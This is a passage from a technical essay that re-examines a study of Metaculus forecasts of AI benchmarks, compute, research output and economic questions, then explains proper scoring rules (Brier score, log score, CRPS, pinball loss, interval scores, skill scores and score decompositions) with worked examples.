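One of those two training questions, on the largest training run by January 2022, also has a faulty entry. The forecast quartiles were 8,407, 16,229 and 31,621 petaFLOPS-days. The question resolved at 13,542, between the lower quartile and the median, so its PIT must lie between 0.25 and 0.50, but the spreadsheet lists 12%. A lognormal distribution fitted to the quartiles gives 0.43. The February 2023 question had a PIT of 0.29, so both training-compute outcomes were somewhat below the median and well within the range the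 forecasters thought likely.

Six other entries clash with their quartiles. Four of the discrepancies are small:

- The best score by February 2023 on COCO, a test of detecting objects in images, has a listed PIT of 78%, although the outcome was below the upper quartile.
- An index of object-detection performance for June 2021 has 51%, although the outcome was below the median.
- The count of reinforcement-learning papers up to June 2021 has 19%, and the combined performance of the TOP500 in November 2022 has 22%. Both outcomes were above the lower quartile.

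The remaining two are larger. For June 2021, the spreadsheet lists 50% for both WikiText-103, a perplexity benchmark, and WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries. But WikiSQL resolved at 87.80, below the forecast's lower quartile of 87.81, and WikiText-103 resolved at 15.79, worse than every quartile of its forecast, so both reversed PITs should be below 0.25. Their exact values are hard to determine because the forecasts concentrated probability in a narrow range next to the outcome.

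An evaluator can test how much these entries matter by interpolating between the quartiles for the other five questions and setting these two PITs to 0, the value least favourable to the claim that forecasters underestimated benchmarks. The mean benchmark PIT then falls from 0.63 to 0.59. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance falls from 0.28 to 0.26 for benchmarks, still above its limit of 0.23, and from 0.51 to 0.41 for compute, level with its limit. The pooled distance rises from 0.13 to about 0.16, also level with its limit. The benchmark finding therefore still holds under this test, but the claim that the pooled forecasts look unbiased is less secure than it first appears.

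### Benchmark forecasts by due date

The 32 benchmark questions closed between September 2020 and April 2021 and fell due in three rounds. The mean calculated from the listed PITs was 0.77 for the 11 questions due in June 2021, 0.65 for the 10 due in January 2022 and 0.47 for the 11 due in February 2023. With the corrections above, the means are 0.67, 0.65 and 0.46. A calibrated forecaster's mean over 11 independent questions would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.09, so the last round shows no underestimation. The groups are small and nobody planned the comparison in advance, but the pattern suggests that the forecasters underestimated progress within about a year rather than benchmark progress in general.

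Judging from Prieto's notes on individual questions, one cause seems to be that forecasters treated a few quiet months as evidence that progress had stalled, when results in the field often arrive in bunches around major conferences. The COCO question due in June 2021 closed four months earlier with quartiles of 57.32, 57.36 and 57.61, a forecast of almost no change from the record at the time. About a month after the close, a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.70, for a PIT of 0.97. Prieto considers this an ordinary improvement for the benchmark. On an index of image classification, the aggregate forecast started close to the eventual outcome and drifted down while no new results appeared.

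This account also fits the February 2023 round. Over nearly two years, a forecaster has to assume something will be published, so the current record influences the forecast less. Prieto also looked for an effect of horizon, using a score of forecast accuracy instead of the PIT, and found none, with or without allowing for category. That score penalizes comparable errors equally in either direction, so it could stay the same while the direction of the errors changed.

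Some of the evidence may also reflect problems with the questions. In the question about Cityscapes, a test of labelling the parts of street scenes, the users' forecast stayed below the published record the whole time the question was open. The published record also differed from the one in the question's description, and Prieto could not explain either fact.

### The largest misses

Two compute questions were about the best performance per dollar of any graphics card, measured in points on a standard graphics test. For June 2021, the median forecast was 62.9 points per dollar and the outcome was 40.8. For January 2022, the median was 68.8 and the outcome was 23.2, about a third of that. Both PITs round to 0. Prieto attributes the misses mainly to a jump in graphics card prices, which he blames on supply problems after the COVID pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

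If we leave out these two questions and correct the January 2022 training question, the remaining eight compute questions have a mean PIT of 0.34 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance also of 0.34, well under the limit of about 0.45 for so few outcomes. Most of the evidence that forecasters overestimate compute therefore comes from one temporary shock.

The misses on papers were individually smaller but more consistent. Six questions asked how many papers researchers would post in reinforcement learning, computer vision and language processing for each of two periods, the year to January 2022 and the two years to February 2023. All six PITs were between 0.02 and 0.06. The language-processing count for the first period was 8,066, while the median forecast was 9,582 and the lower quartile 9,142. Prieto attributes the misses to forecasters expecting exponential growth to continue when growth turned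 out to be unusually weak. The two periods share eleven months, so a single slowdown affected both sets of questions.

In the economic category, the spreadsheet lists Alphabet's market value in February 2023 as $1.05 trillion. The median forecast was $1.84 trillion, and the PIT was 0.01. The company was worth about $1.46 trillion when the question closed in April 2021, and Prieto considers the median surprisingly bullish even before the 2022 fall in share prices. A question on a technology-share fund's price that same month in 2023 had a PIT of 0.04, probably for the same reason.

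The largest miss in relative terms was on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game used to test AI systems. The median forecast for the best score by February 2023 was about 1.5 million, 34 times the outcome of 43,791. But the outcome was at the bottom of the question's range, where the forecast also had a peak, so the listed PIT of 0 exaggerates the error.

Prieto also writes that when a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10% quantile than between that quantile and the median. The PITs in the spreadsheet don't support this as stated, because 14 were below 0.10 and 24 were between 0.10 and 0.50. Still, if the forecasts had been calibrated, only about 8 of those 38 would have been below 0.10.

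### How far the forecasts beat chance

Prieto measured accuracy with a log score. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the outcome divided by the density of a flat forecast over the question's whole range. Higher scores are better here, though many sources reverse the sign. A score of 0 means the forecast gave the outcome the same density as the flat forecast, and a score of 1 means it gave twice that density.

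The average score over the 69 questions was 0.701, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above 0. The average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. A mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Their forecasts averaged 1.766 over 11 continuous questions and showed no sign of bias. Prieto concluded that the tournament forecasts narrowly beat chance, either because the questions were harder or because the tournament attracted less careful forecasting.

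Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, thought two of these comparisons could be misleading. He gave the example of a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice. A flat forecast gives each of the 11 possible sums a probability of 1/11, and only the sums from 5 to 9 are more likely than that. Those sums come up two-thirds of the time, so even the perfect forecast beats the flat one on only 67% of throws. A figure of 70% therefore doesn't show that forecasters were barely better than chance. Mühlbacher also said that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so comparing them with the site-wide average was somewhat unfair. Prieto called this an important caveat if the typical question closes much nearer to its outcome. He replied to the dice example that a forecaster should be compared with the best simple forecast available, which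 he had assumed was a flat one for these questions. Metaculus reviewed its AI questions itself and concluded that its forecasts robustly outperformed naive baselines.

The average is also sensitive to a few questions. The 69 scores add up to 48.3. Five benchmark questions whose outcomes were at or near the existing record contribute 26.5 of that, and the two questions on graphics cards subtract 13.7. On one Montezuma's Revenge question, the forecast had a PIT of 0 because almost all its probability lay above the outcome, yet it had the highest log score of all 69, at 6.82, because its density at the outcome was high.

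### Whether the benchmark bias was real

In a comment on 1 August 2023, Mühlbacher asked how likely Prieto thought it was that the category biases were a statistical artefact rather than a persistent fault. In particular, he asked for the probability that Metaculus would again underestimate benchmark progress on a similar number of new questions.

Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He did not give a probability for new questions, noting that forecasters might have learned from experience and become more optimistic, as he had, or that AI progress might slow down, although he wouldn't bet on that. He thought the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other categories because they had fewer questions and some were affected by special circumstances, such as the rise in graphics-card prices.

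A confidence of 80% seems reasonable. If the benchmark forecasts had been calibrated and the outcomes independent, the mean of 32 PITs would have a standard error of 0.051. A mean of 0.63 is 2.5 standard errors above 0.5, and chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about 1% of the time. With the corrected mean of 0.59, that probability is about 7%. Both calculations overstate the evidence, because the 32 questions track only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them asked about two or three times. The result may also depend on when the evaluator takes the forecast. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, published in 2021, used the users' forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred, though its sample included yes-or-no questions and questions about dates.

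On 8 August Mühlbacher announced a new Metaculus question to measure how far the platform's users continued to underestimate benchmark progress. Forecasters were to give a distribution with a mean of about 0.5 if they expected good calibration, above 0.5 if they expected further underestimation, and below 0.5 if they expected users to overreact to Prieto's study. The question concerned the community prediction, a different aggregate from the one Prieto studied. Because Mühlbacher also encouraged users to revise their benchmark forecasts if the new question indicated a bias, a result near 0.5 could mean either that the original bias was an accident or that forecasters had corrected it. Several web searches found neither the question's page nor any record of how it resolved.

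General web searches, which did not cover preprint archives or news databases, also found no PIT analysis of AI questions from 2024 to 2026. Two reports assess recent forecasts in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* assesses the accuracy of forecasts on 38 resolved questions from a tournament on existential risk, some of them about AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with outcomes on five benchmarks related to AI research and, like AI Futures Project, finds the forecasts about right. This is some evidence that people no longer underestimate benchmark scores as the Metaculus users did in 2021, but the respondents were a different group. Epoch AI loosely describes them as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040, so they may have been more optimistic about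 benchmarks from the start.

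## Proper scoring rules for whole distributions

The informed and the long-run forecaster can both produce flat PIT histograms, so an evaluator needs a scoring rule to tell them apart. A scoring rule is a formula that turns one forecast distribution and one outcome into a number. The evaluator averages these numbers over many questions and ranks forecasters by the average. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better, except where a source uses the opposite sign.

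### Why a score has to be proper

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that some training run will pass 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP this year. The evaluator charges a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability p and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster then expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The expected penalty falls as p rises, so the best report is 100%. Its expected penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for an honest report of 70%.

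Squaring the distance removes the incentive to exaggerate. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p equals q. In the example, the expected penalty is now 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

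The same definition applies to whole distributions. S(P, Q) is the average penalty for a forecaster who reports the distribution P when outcomes come from Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. John McCarthy first stated this requirement clearly in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

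The squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting a false mean, but all distributions with the same mean get the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to report the spread honestly.

Some natural scores for densities are not proper. One example is the density a forecaster gave to the outcome, with higher scores being better. If a forecaster's honest forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.472 (the width of the February 2023 compute forecast in base-10 logarithms), they would expect a score of 0.60 for reporting it and 0.84 for reporting a distribution an eighth as wide around the same centre.

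Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, give a recipe that covers practically all proper scores. For a yes-or-no event it has a simple picture:

1. Draw a dome-shaped curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1.
2. To score a report of p, draw the straight line that touches the dome at p.
3. Read off the line's height at 1 if the event happened, or at 0 if it didn't.

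A forecaster who believes q expects a penalty equal to the line's height at q. A line that touches the dome never passes below it, so the lowest possible height at q is the dome's own height, and only the line that touches the dome at q reaches it. The dome p(1 − p) produces the Brier score, and infinitely many other domes produce other proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery use the opposite sign, so higher scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel say most newer work treats scores as penalties.

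Propriety guarantees only that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who wants to finish first in a contest may do better with a bolder forecast than they believe, because a close second is no better for them than last place. Modifying a proper score can also make it improper. Medical statisticians adapted the CRPS for patients known only to have survived past a certain time, and Waghmare and Ziegel report that other researchers later found the adapted score to be improper.

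### The log score

The log score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density and y the outcome. Taking the logarithm is enough to make the improper density reward above strictly proper. To see this, suppose outcomes come from a distribution with density g. A forecaster who reports f has an expected score of −∫ g ln f, and one who reports g has −∫ g ln g. The difference between them is

∫ g(y) ln[g(y) / f(y)] dy,

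which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It can't be negative. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = f/g gives ∫ g ln(f/g) ≤ ∫ (f − g) = 0, because both densities have a total probability of 1. Any forecast other than g therefore has a worse expected score than g.

The divergence shows what overconfidence costs on average. If the true distribution and the forecast are both normal with the same mean, and the forecast's standard deviation is r times the true one, the expected extra penalty is

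ln r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2.

Under the log score, a forecast twice as wide as it should be receives a penalty of 0.32, and one half as wide receives a penalty of 0.81. At an eighth of the correct width, the penalty is 29.4. The log score therefore penalizes narrow forecasts much more than wide ones.

A log score means little on its own because density depends on the unit of measurement, but the scores of two forecasters on the same question can be compared. If one forecaster's score is lower by 1, that forecaster gave the outcome e times (about 2.7 times) the density that the other did.

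### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. Any threshold x turns a continuous forecast into a yes-or-no forecast, because F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be at most x. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at all thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise.

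The outcome of the compute forecast fell between the forecast's lower quartile and its median. The forecast gave a 25% chance that the outcome would be at or below the lower quartile, which it wasn't, so the Brier score at that threshold is 0.25² = 0.0625. It gave a 50% chance that the outcome would be at or below the median, which it was, so the score there is 0.25. The penalty is largest, at 0.50, just above the outcome, where the forecast gave only a 29% chance of an outcome that low. With compute in base-10 logarithms, the total area under the curve of penalties is 0.165. Thresholds above the outcome contribute 0.150 of this, because most of the forecast probability lay there.

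The Brier calculation also proves that the CRPS is strictly proper. If the true probability of an outcome at or below a threshold x is G(x) and the forecaster reports F(x), the expected extra penalty at that threshold is [F(x) − G(x)]². Integrating over all thresholds gives ∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx, which is zero only if the two CDFs are the same. The proof requires distributions with finite means.

An equivalent formula uses two independent draws from the forecast, X and X′:

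CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. The formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. A threshold below the outcome separates X from y with probability F, and X from X′ with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives F − F(1 − F) = F², the Brier score at that threshold. Above the outcome, the same subtraction gives (1 − F)². Without the second term the score would be improper, because a forecaster could reduce the expected distance by putting all the probability on the median.

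For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. The average distance from a draw to the outcome is σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z)}, where φ is the standard normal density. Two draws are 2σ/√π apart on average. Subtracting half of that gives

CRPS = σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}.

For the compute question, z is −0.54. The average distance to the outcome is 0.431 and half the average distance between draws is 0.266, so the CRPS is again 0.165.

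The CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. A CRPS of 0.165 in base-10 logarithms is therefore the score of a single-number forecast that was wrong by a factor of 10^0.165, or about 1.46. The CRPS also equals twice the average, over all quantile levels, of the pinball loss, which is a proper score for a single quantile.

The second formula is convenient when a trend model produces a sample rather than a curve. The evaluator averages the distance from each draw to the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of different draws. To use the log score, the evaluator would first have to smooth the sample into a density, and the score would partly reflect the smoothing.

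### The compute forecast at different widths

The forecast's density at the outcome was 0.73 per unit of base-10 logarithm, so its log score is −ln 0.73, or about 0.32. The table compares this forecast with invented ones that have the same median but different widths.

| Width of forecast | Standard deviation | Log score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice the original | 0.944 | 0.90 | 0.248 |
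| Original | 0.472 | 0.32 | 0.165 |
| Half | 0.236 | 0.07 | 0.157 |
| A quarter | 0.118 | 1.15 | 0.191 |
| An eighth | 0.059 | 7.56 | 0.223 |
| All probability on the median | 0 | infinite | 0.257 |

Both scores would have been slightly better if the distribution had been half as wide, because the median missed by only 0.54 standard deviations. This doesn't mean the forecasters should have been more confident, since the best width for a single outcome can be known only afterwards. If their distribution was correct, halving its width would have worsened the log score by 0.81 on average.

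As a forecast narrows, the log score penalizes overconfidence without limit, while the CRPS penalizes it roughly in proportion to how far off the forecast was. The log score of a normal forecast contains the term z²/2, which quadruples each time the width halves. At an eighth of the width, the forecast implied a chance of about one in 150,000 of an outcome so low, and the log score is 7.56. At a sixteenth it would be about 35. The CRPS rises only from 0.191 at a quarter of the width to 0.223 at an eighth, and further narrowing can never push it above 0.257, the distance between the median and the outcome.

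One bad miss can dominate an average of log scores. A forecaster who beats a rival by 0.3 on each of 20 questions but loses by 7 on the next has the worse total.

The CRPS can be lenient towards overconfident forecasts. It gives a better score to the forecast at an eighth of the width than to the one at twice the width (0.223 against 0.248), although the wide forecast gave the outcome about 780 times as much density. For normal forecasts with the correct mean, the expected extra CRPS is 0.05 true standard deviations at half the correct width and 0.09 at twice the correct width, so on average it also penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence. The log score reverses this ranking, with expected penalties of 0.81 and 0.32. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. An evaluator should therefore choose a score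 that suits the use of the forecasts. Choosing it before seeing the results also prevents the evaluator from picking the score that favours a preferred forecaster.

### Local and non-local scores

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. It is essentially the only smooth proper score that is local in this sense. The CRPS is non-local because it depends on the whole distribution.

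The argument for local scores is that forecasters should be judged only on the probability they gave to what happened, not on how they divided the rest among other outcomes. If each forecast takes earlier outcomes into account, a forecaster's log scores also sum to minus the logarithm of the density they gave to the entire record. The difference between two forecasters' sums is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, a standard statistical measure of how strongly the record favours one over the other.

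The case for non-local scores is that near misses should get some credit. If a benchmark record turns out to be 80%, a forecaster who was sure of 79% did better than one who was sure of 30%, but both get an infinitely bad log score if neither gave any density to 80%. A score that uses only the density at the outcome also depends on details of the curve's shape that the forecaster may not have thought about. In an extreme case from Prieto's record, the Montezuma's Revenge forecast got the best log score because of its narrow peak. The CRPS would have penalized it for the probability it placed far above the outcome.

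A commenter asked Metaculus which kind of score was preferable. The person who replied said that local scores have better theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. They also found local scores more intuitive, but thought most forecasters disagreed.

For AI quantities, the choice between the CRPS and the log score depends largely on the consequences of a surprise. A company deciding how much computing capacity to build loses more the further its forecast is from demand, which resembles how the CRPS penalizes errors. The log score is better suited to someone deciding whether a sudden jump in capabilities can be ruled out, because they need to know whether the forecaster gives realistic probabilities to unlikely values. This holds only if the forecaster drew the tails deliberately. Reporting both scores takes little extra work and shows when the ranking depends on which one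 is used.

### Baselines and skill

An average CRPS of 0.165 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. Evaluators therefore compare it with the score of a simple baseline on the same questions:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean score) / (baseline's mean score).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. This ratio works for the CRPS, which has a natural zero. The zero point of a log score depends on the unit, so evaluators subtract the baseline's score instead. Prieto's base-2 average of 0.701 is such a difference, and it means that the forecasts gave the outcomes a geometric average of about 1.6 times the density that a flat forecast would have given them.

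In 2023 Metaculus used the CRPS to score forecasts on its 88 resolved continuous questions about AI. It first rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS an average of Brier scores over all thresholds in the range. It then averaged each question's score over the time the question was open, so each forecast counted in proportion to how long it stood. The community forecast is a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. The Metaculus forecast also weights users by past performance and pushes the result towards greater confidence. The baseline was a uniform distribution over the range.

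| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Skill against the uniform baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Community | 0.096 | 44% |
| Metaculus | 0.103 | 40% |
| Uniform | 0.172 | 0% |

By resampling the questions, Metaculus estimated a chance of less than 0.1% that luck could account for the community's lead over the baseline.

The community forecast led on the log score as well as the CRPS. The platform's track-record page gives it a log score of 0.969, against 0.842 for the Metaculus forecast. One commenter initially took this to mean that the community forecast was 13.1% worse, but corrected the claim after Metaculus replied that higher log scores are better on that page, although lower is better for the CRPS. In the same reply, Metaculus attributed the gap on the log score mainly to overconfidence. On the AI questions with the worst scores, the community forecast was already too confident, and the adjustment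 towards greater confidence made the Metaculus forecast worse still.

The forecasts did beat the uniform baseline, but this doesn't show much foresight, because forecasters usually know the current value of a quantity and the baseline ignores it. Guessing the middle of each range would not have helped much, however. On a range from 0 to 1, a uniform forecast has a CRPS of [y³ + (1 − y)³]/3, which is 0.083 if the outcome is in the middle and 0.333 if it is at either end. Outcomes scattered evenly over the range would give an average of 0.167, close to the 0.172 that Metaculus found.

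In an invented example, a benchmark record stands at 70% and then rises to 80%. A uniform forecast from 0% to 100% has a CRPS of 0.173. A forecaster who knows only that a record can't fall, and spreads the probability evenly from 70% to 100%, gets 0.033 and a skill of 81%. Someone who predicts no change gets 0.10 and a skill of 42%, and neither forecast requires any insight into AI progress. Metaculus's 44% would be more informative alongside the score of a no-change or simple trend forecast on the same 88 questions.

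Time-averaging complicates the result further because it includes forecasts made late in a question's life, when the answer may be partly known. Prieto used only the forecast at closing and concluded that forecasters narrowly beat chance. Metaculus's selection included a series called "Forecasting AI Progress", so its 88 questions probably include many of Prieto's 69. The two assessments seem to differ in tone partly because they use different scores and timing.

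Metaculus also concluded that its users did better on continuous questions than on yes-or-no ones, where the community had a Brier score of 0.207. The two scores are on the same scale, but the tasks aren't equally hard. A continuous question includes many thresholds far from any plausible outcome, on which almost anyone would score well. The baselines reflect some of this difference, at 0.172 for a uniform distribution on continuous questions and 0.25 for always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions. The community's skill relative to the baseline was 17% on yes-or-no questions, still well below the 44% on continuous ones, though this comparison depends on the two baselines being equally easy to beat.

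Meteorologists often use a tougher baseline, called climatology, which is the distribution of all the outcomes. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, use it to compare AI weather models with models based on physics. If an evaluator issues this distribution for every question, its mean CRPS is half the average distance between two outcomes:

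(1 / 2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Pooling unlike cases can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose half the questions concern a hard benchmark with outcomes near 20%, and half an easy one with outcomes near 80%. If outcomes on the same benchmark differ by 4 points on average, and outcomes on different benchmarks by 60, the pooled baseline has a CRPS of 16 points. A forecaster who gives each benchmark its own historical distribution gets 2 points. That is an apparent skill of 88%, earned just by knowing which benchmark is harder. With a separate baseline for each benchmark, the skill would be zero. A climatological baseline also uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made, which gives it a serious advantage for quantities that rise every year.

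### Splitting the mean CRPS into parts

A skill score shows how much better than the baseline a forecaster did, without showing what went wrong. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Forecasts*, compared many forecasting methods and found that calibration, sharpness and accuracy could favour substantially different ones. A decomposition splits the mean score to show where a forecaster gained and lost:

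mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The idea goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who split the Brier score this way in 1973. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to ten events, of which six happen, and a 20% chance to ten others, of which two happen. The evaluator computes three mean Brier scores:

- The forecasts as issued score 0.22.
- Recalibrated forecasts, which replace each stated probability with the observed frequency (60% and 20%), score 0.20.
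- A constant forecast of the overall frequency, 40%, scores 0.24.

Miscalibration is how much recalibrating improves the score, 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant one, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, which measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, 0.24, which depends only on the outcomes. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

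The decomposition of the CRPS distinguishes the informed forecaster from the long-run forecaster in the earlier simulation. Both have zero miscalibration and an uncertainty of 0.80. The informed forecaster has a discrimination of 0.23, which lowers the CRPS to 0.56. The long-run forecaster issues the same distribution every time and so has zero discrimination.

The recalibration step is difficult with real continuous forecasts because Murphy's method groups identical forecasts, and two continuous distributions are rarely identical. If every forecast is in its own group, recalibration turns each into a spike at its outcome, with a CRPS of zero. The whole score then counts as miscalibration, even for an excellent forecaster.

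*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) solves this by requiring the recalibrated forecasts to keep the order of the originals. One forecast ranks below another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to outcomes at or below that threshold. Among all sets of distributions that keep this order, the method finds the one with the lowest mean CRPS. The original forecasts and a constant forecast both keep the order, so neither can have a lower mean CRPS than the recalibrated set. Miscalibration and discrimination therefore can't be negative, which an older and popular decomposition doesn't guarantee.

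Arnold and colleagues applied this decomposition to forecasts of the next day's rainfall at Frankfurt airport, each made of 52 runs of a weather model. The mean CRPS was 0.75 millimetres, with an uncertainty of 1.21, a miscalibration of 0.34 and a discrimination of 0.80. The model was good at telling wet days from dry ones, and miscalibration accounted for nearly half of its mean CRPS. Three other decompositions they tried put miscalibration between 0.08 and 0.18, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

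In forecasts of rainfall one to five days ahead at four European airports, the mean CRPS rose with the horizon because discrimination fell. Statistical corrections to the raw forecasts improved the overall score. Correction methods that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better than more flexible methods but were less well calibrated.

The order-preserving method has a weakness that matters for AI forecasts. It cannot rank two distributions that cross, and normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross somewhere. If most pairs of forecasts cross, few rankings remain, and the recalibrated distributions again shrink towards spikes at the outcomes. Arnold and colleagues deal with crossings far out in the tails by cutting off the distributions beyond the range of observed outcomes, which changes the mean CRPS very little. This works less well when forecasts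 cross in the middle, as they often will if forecasters are much more certain about some questions than others. With only a few dozen questions, the recalibration also fits chance patterns in the outcomes, so it tends to overstate both miscalibration and discrimination.

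## Forecasts given only as medians, quantiles or intervals

The log score requires a density and the CRPS requires a full CDF, but most published AI forecasts consist of a few quantiles, an interval or only a median. An evaluator can apply proper scores to quantiles and intervals, and can also count how often outcomes fall below each quantile or inside each interval. A median alone shows only the direction and size of the error.

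### Pinball loss

Suppose a forecaster gives q as the quantile at level τ, so that τ is 0.25 for the lower quartile. The pinball loss for an outcome y is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q.

The pinball loss for a median forecast is half the absolute error. For a lower-quartile forecast, the loss per unit of error is three times as large when the forecast is above the outcome as when it is below.

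These weights make honesty the best policy. If the forecaster raises q by a small step, the loss grows by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome lies below q and shrinks by τ per unit when it lies above. The forecaster believes these cases have probabilities F(q) and 1 − F(q), so the expected change per unit is

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × [1 − F(q)] = F(q) − τ.

Raising q therefore lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe.

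The February 2023 question on the largest training run provides a worked example. In base-10 logarithms, the outcome was 4.501.

| Quantile | Forecast | Distance to outcome | Weight | Pinball loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4.430 | 0.071 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 4.758 | 0.257 | 0.50 | 0.128 |
| 75% | 5.067 | 0.566 | 0.25 | 0.141 |

The average loss is 0.096. Doubling it gives 0.192, while the lognormal distribution fitted to the same quartiles has a CRPS of 0.165. The doubled average is 0.178 with the nine deciles of the fitted distribution and 0.166 with its 99 percentiles. Quartiles alone give too high a figure here because they leave out the extreme levels, where the losses are small. An evaluator should therefore compare forecasters only on the same set of levels.

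To see why the two scores agree in the limit, let the level run from 0 to 1. The quantile x then passes through every possible value, and twice the average loss becomes

2 ∫ F(x)(y − x)f(x) dx over x below y, plus 2 ∫ [1 − F(x)](x − y)f(x) dx over x above y.

Since 2F(x)f(x) is the derivative of F(x)², integration by parts turns the first part into the integral of F(x)² below the outcome. It likewise turns the second part into the integral of [1 − F(x)]² above the outcome. The CRPS is the sum of these two integrals.

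A single "best guess" needs a definition before it can be scored. For the fitted compute distribution, the median is about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days, the mean about 103,000 and the mode, or most likely value, about 18,000. Pinball loss at the 50% level rewards reporting the median, while squared error rewards reporting the mean. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute that applies pinball loss to questions asking for quantiles, typically the three quartiles, and squared error to questions asking for one number.

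### The interval score

An interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α has the score

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

The second term is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. The whole score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two limits, treated as quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. The score is therefore proper for an interval that leaves probability α/2 on each side, and the evaluator should tell forecasters in advance that this is the interval to report.

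Cotra's central 60% interval for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 runs from 15 to 40 hours. For a 60% interval, α is 0.4, so each hour by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds a five-point penalty. The invented rival forecast with the same median has an interval of 21 to 27 hours.

| Outcome | Cotra's interval | Rival's interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 hours | 25 | 6 |
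| 40 hours | 25 | 71 |
| 50 hours | 75 | 121 |

The rival scores better for any outcome between 17.2 and 30.8 hours, and Cotra scores better outside that range. Beyond 40 hours, both penalties grow at the same rate, so the gap stays at 46 points.

### Slots and coverage

Three quartiles divide the outcomes into four slots, each with a 25% probability. The slot that contains the outcome gives a coarse PIT, such as 0.25 to 0.50 for the compute question. An outcome of 50 hours would be in the top slot of Cotra's forecast, with a PIT between 0.8 and 1.

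Over many forecasts, the evaluator compares the number of outcomes in each slot with the expected number. If the forecasts were half as wide as they should be, 37% of outcomes would fall in each outer slot and 13% in each inner one. If they were the right width but half a standard deviation too low, the slots would hold 12%, 19%, 26% and 43% of outcomes, from lowest to highest.

Pearson's chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the slots. With four slots, a total above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. Without sampling noise, either fault would push the total past that threshold after about 36 independent forecasts. So for these two faults, the chi-squared test on quartile slots does better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on exact PITs.

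A coverage check combines the inner slots and counts only whether the outcome was inside the interval, so it loses the direction of the misses. For the forecasts that are too low, the central 50% intervals contain 45% of outcomes. That looks almost right, even though misses above the interval outnumber misses below it by more than three to one.

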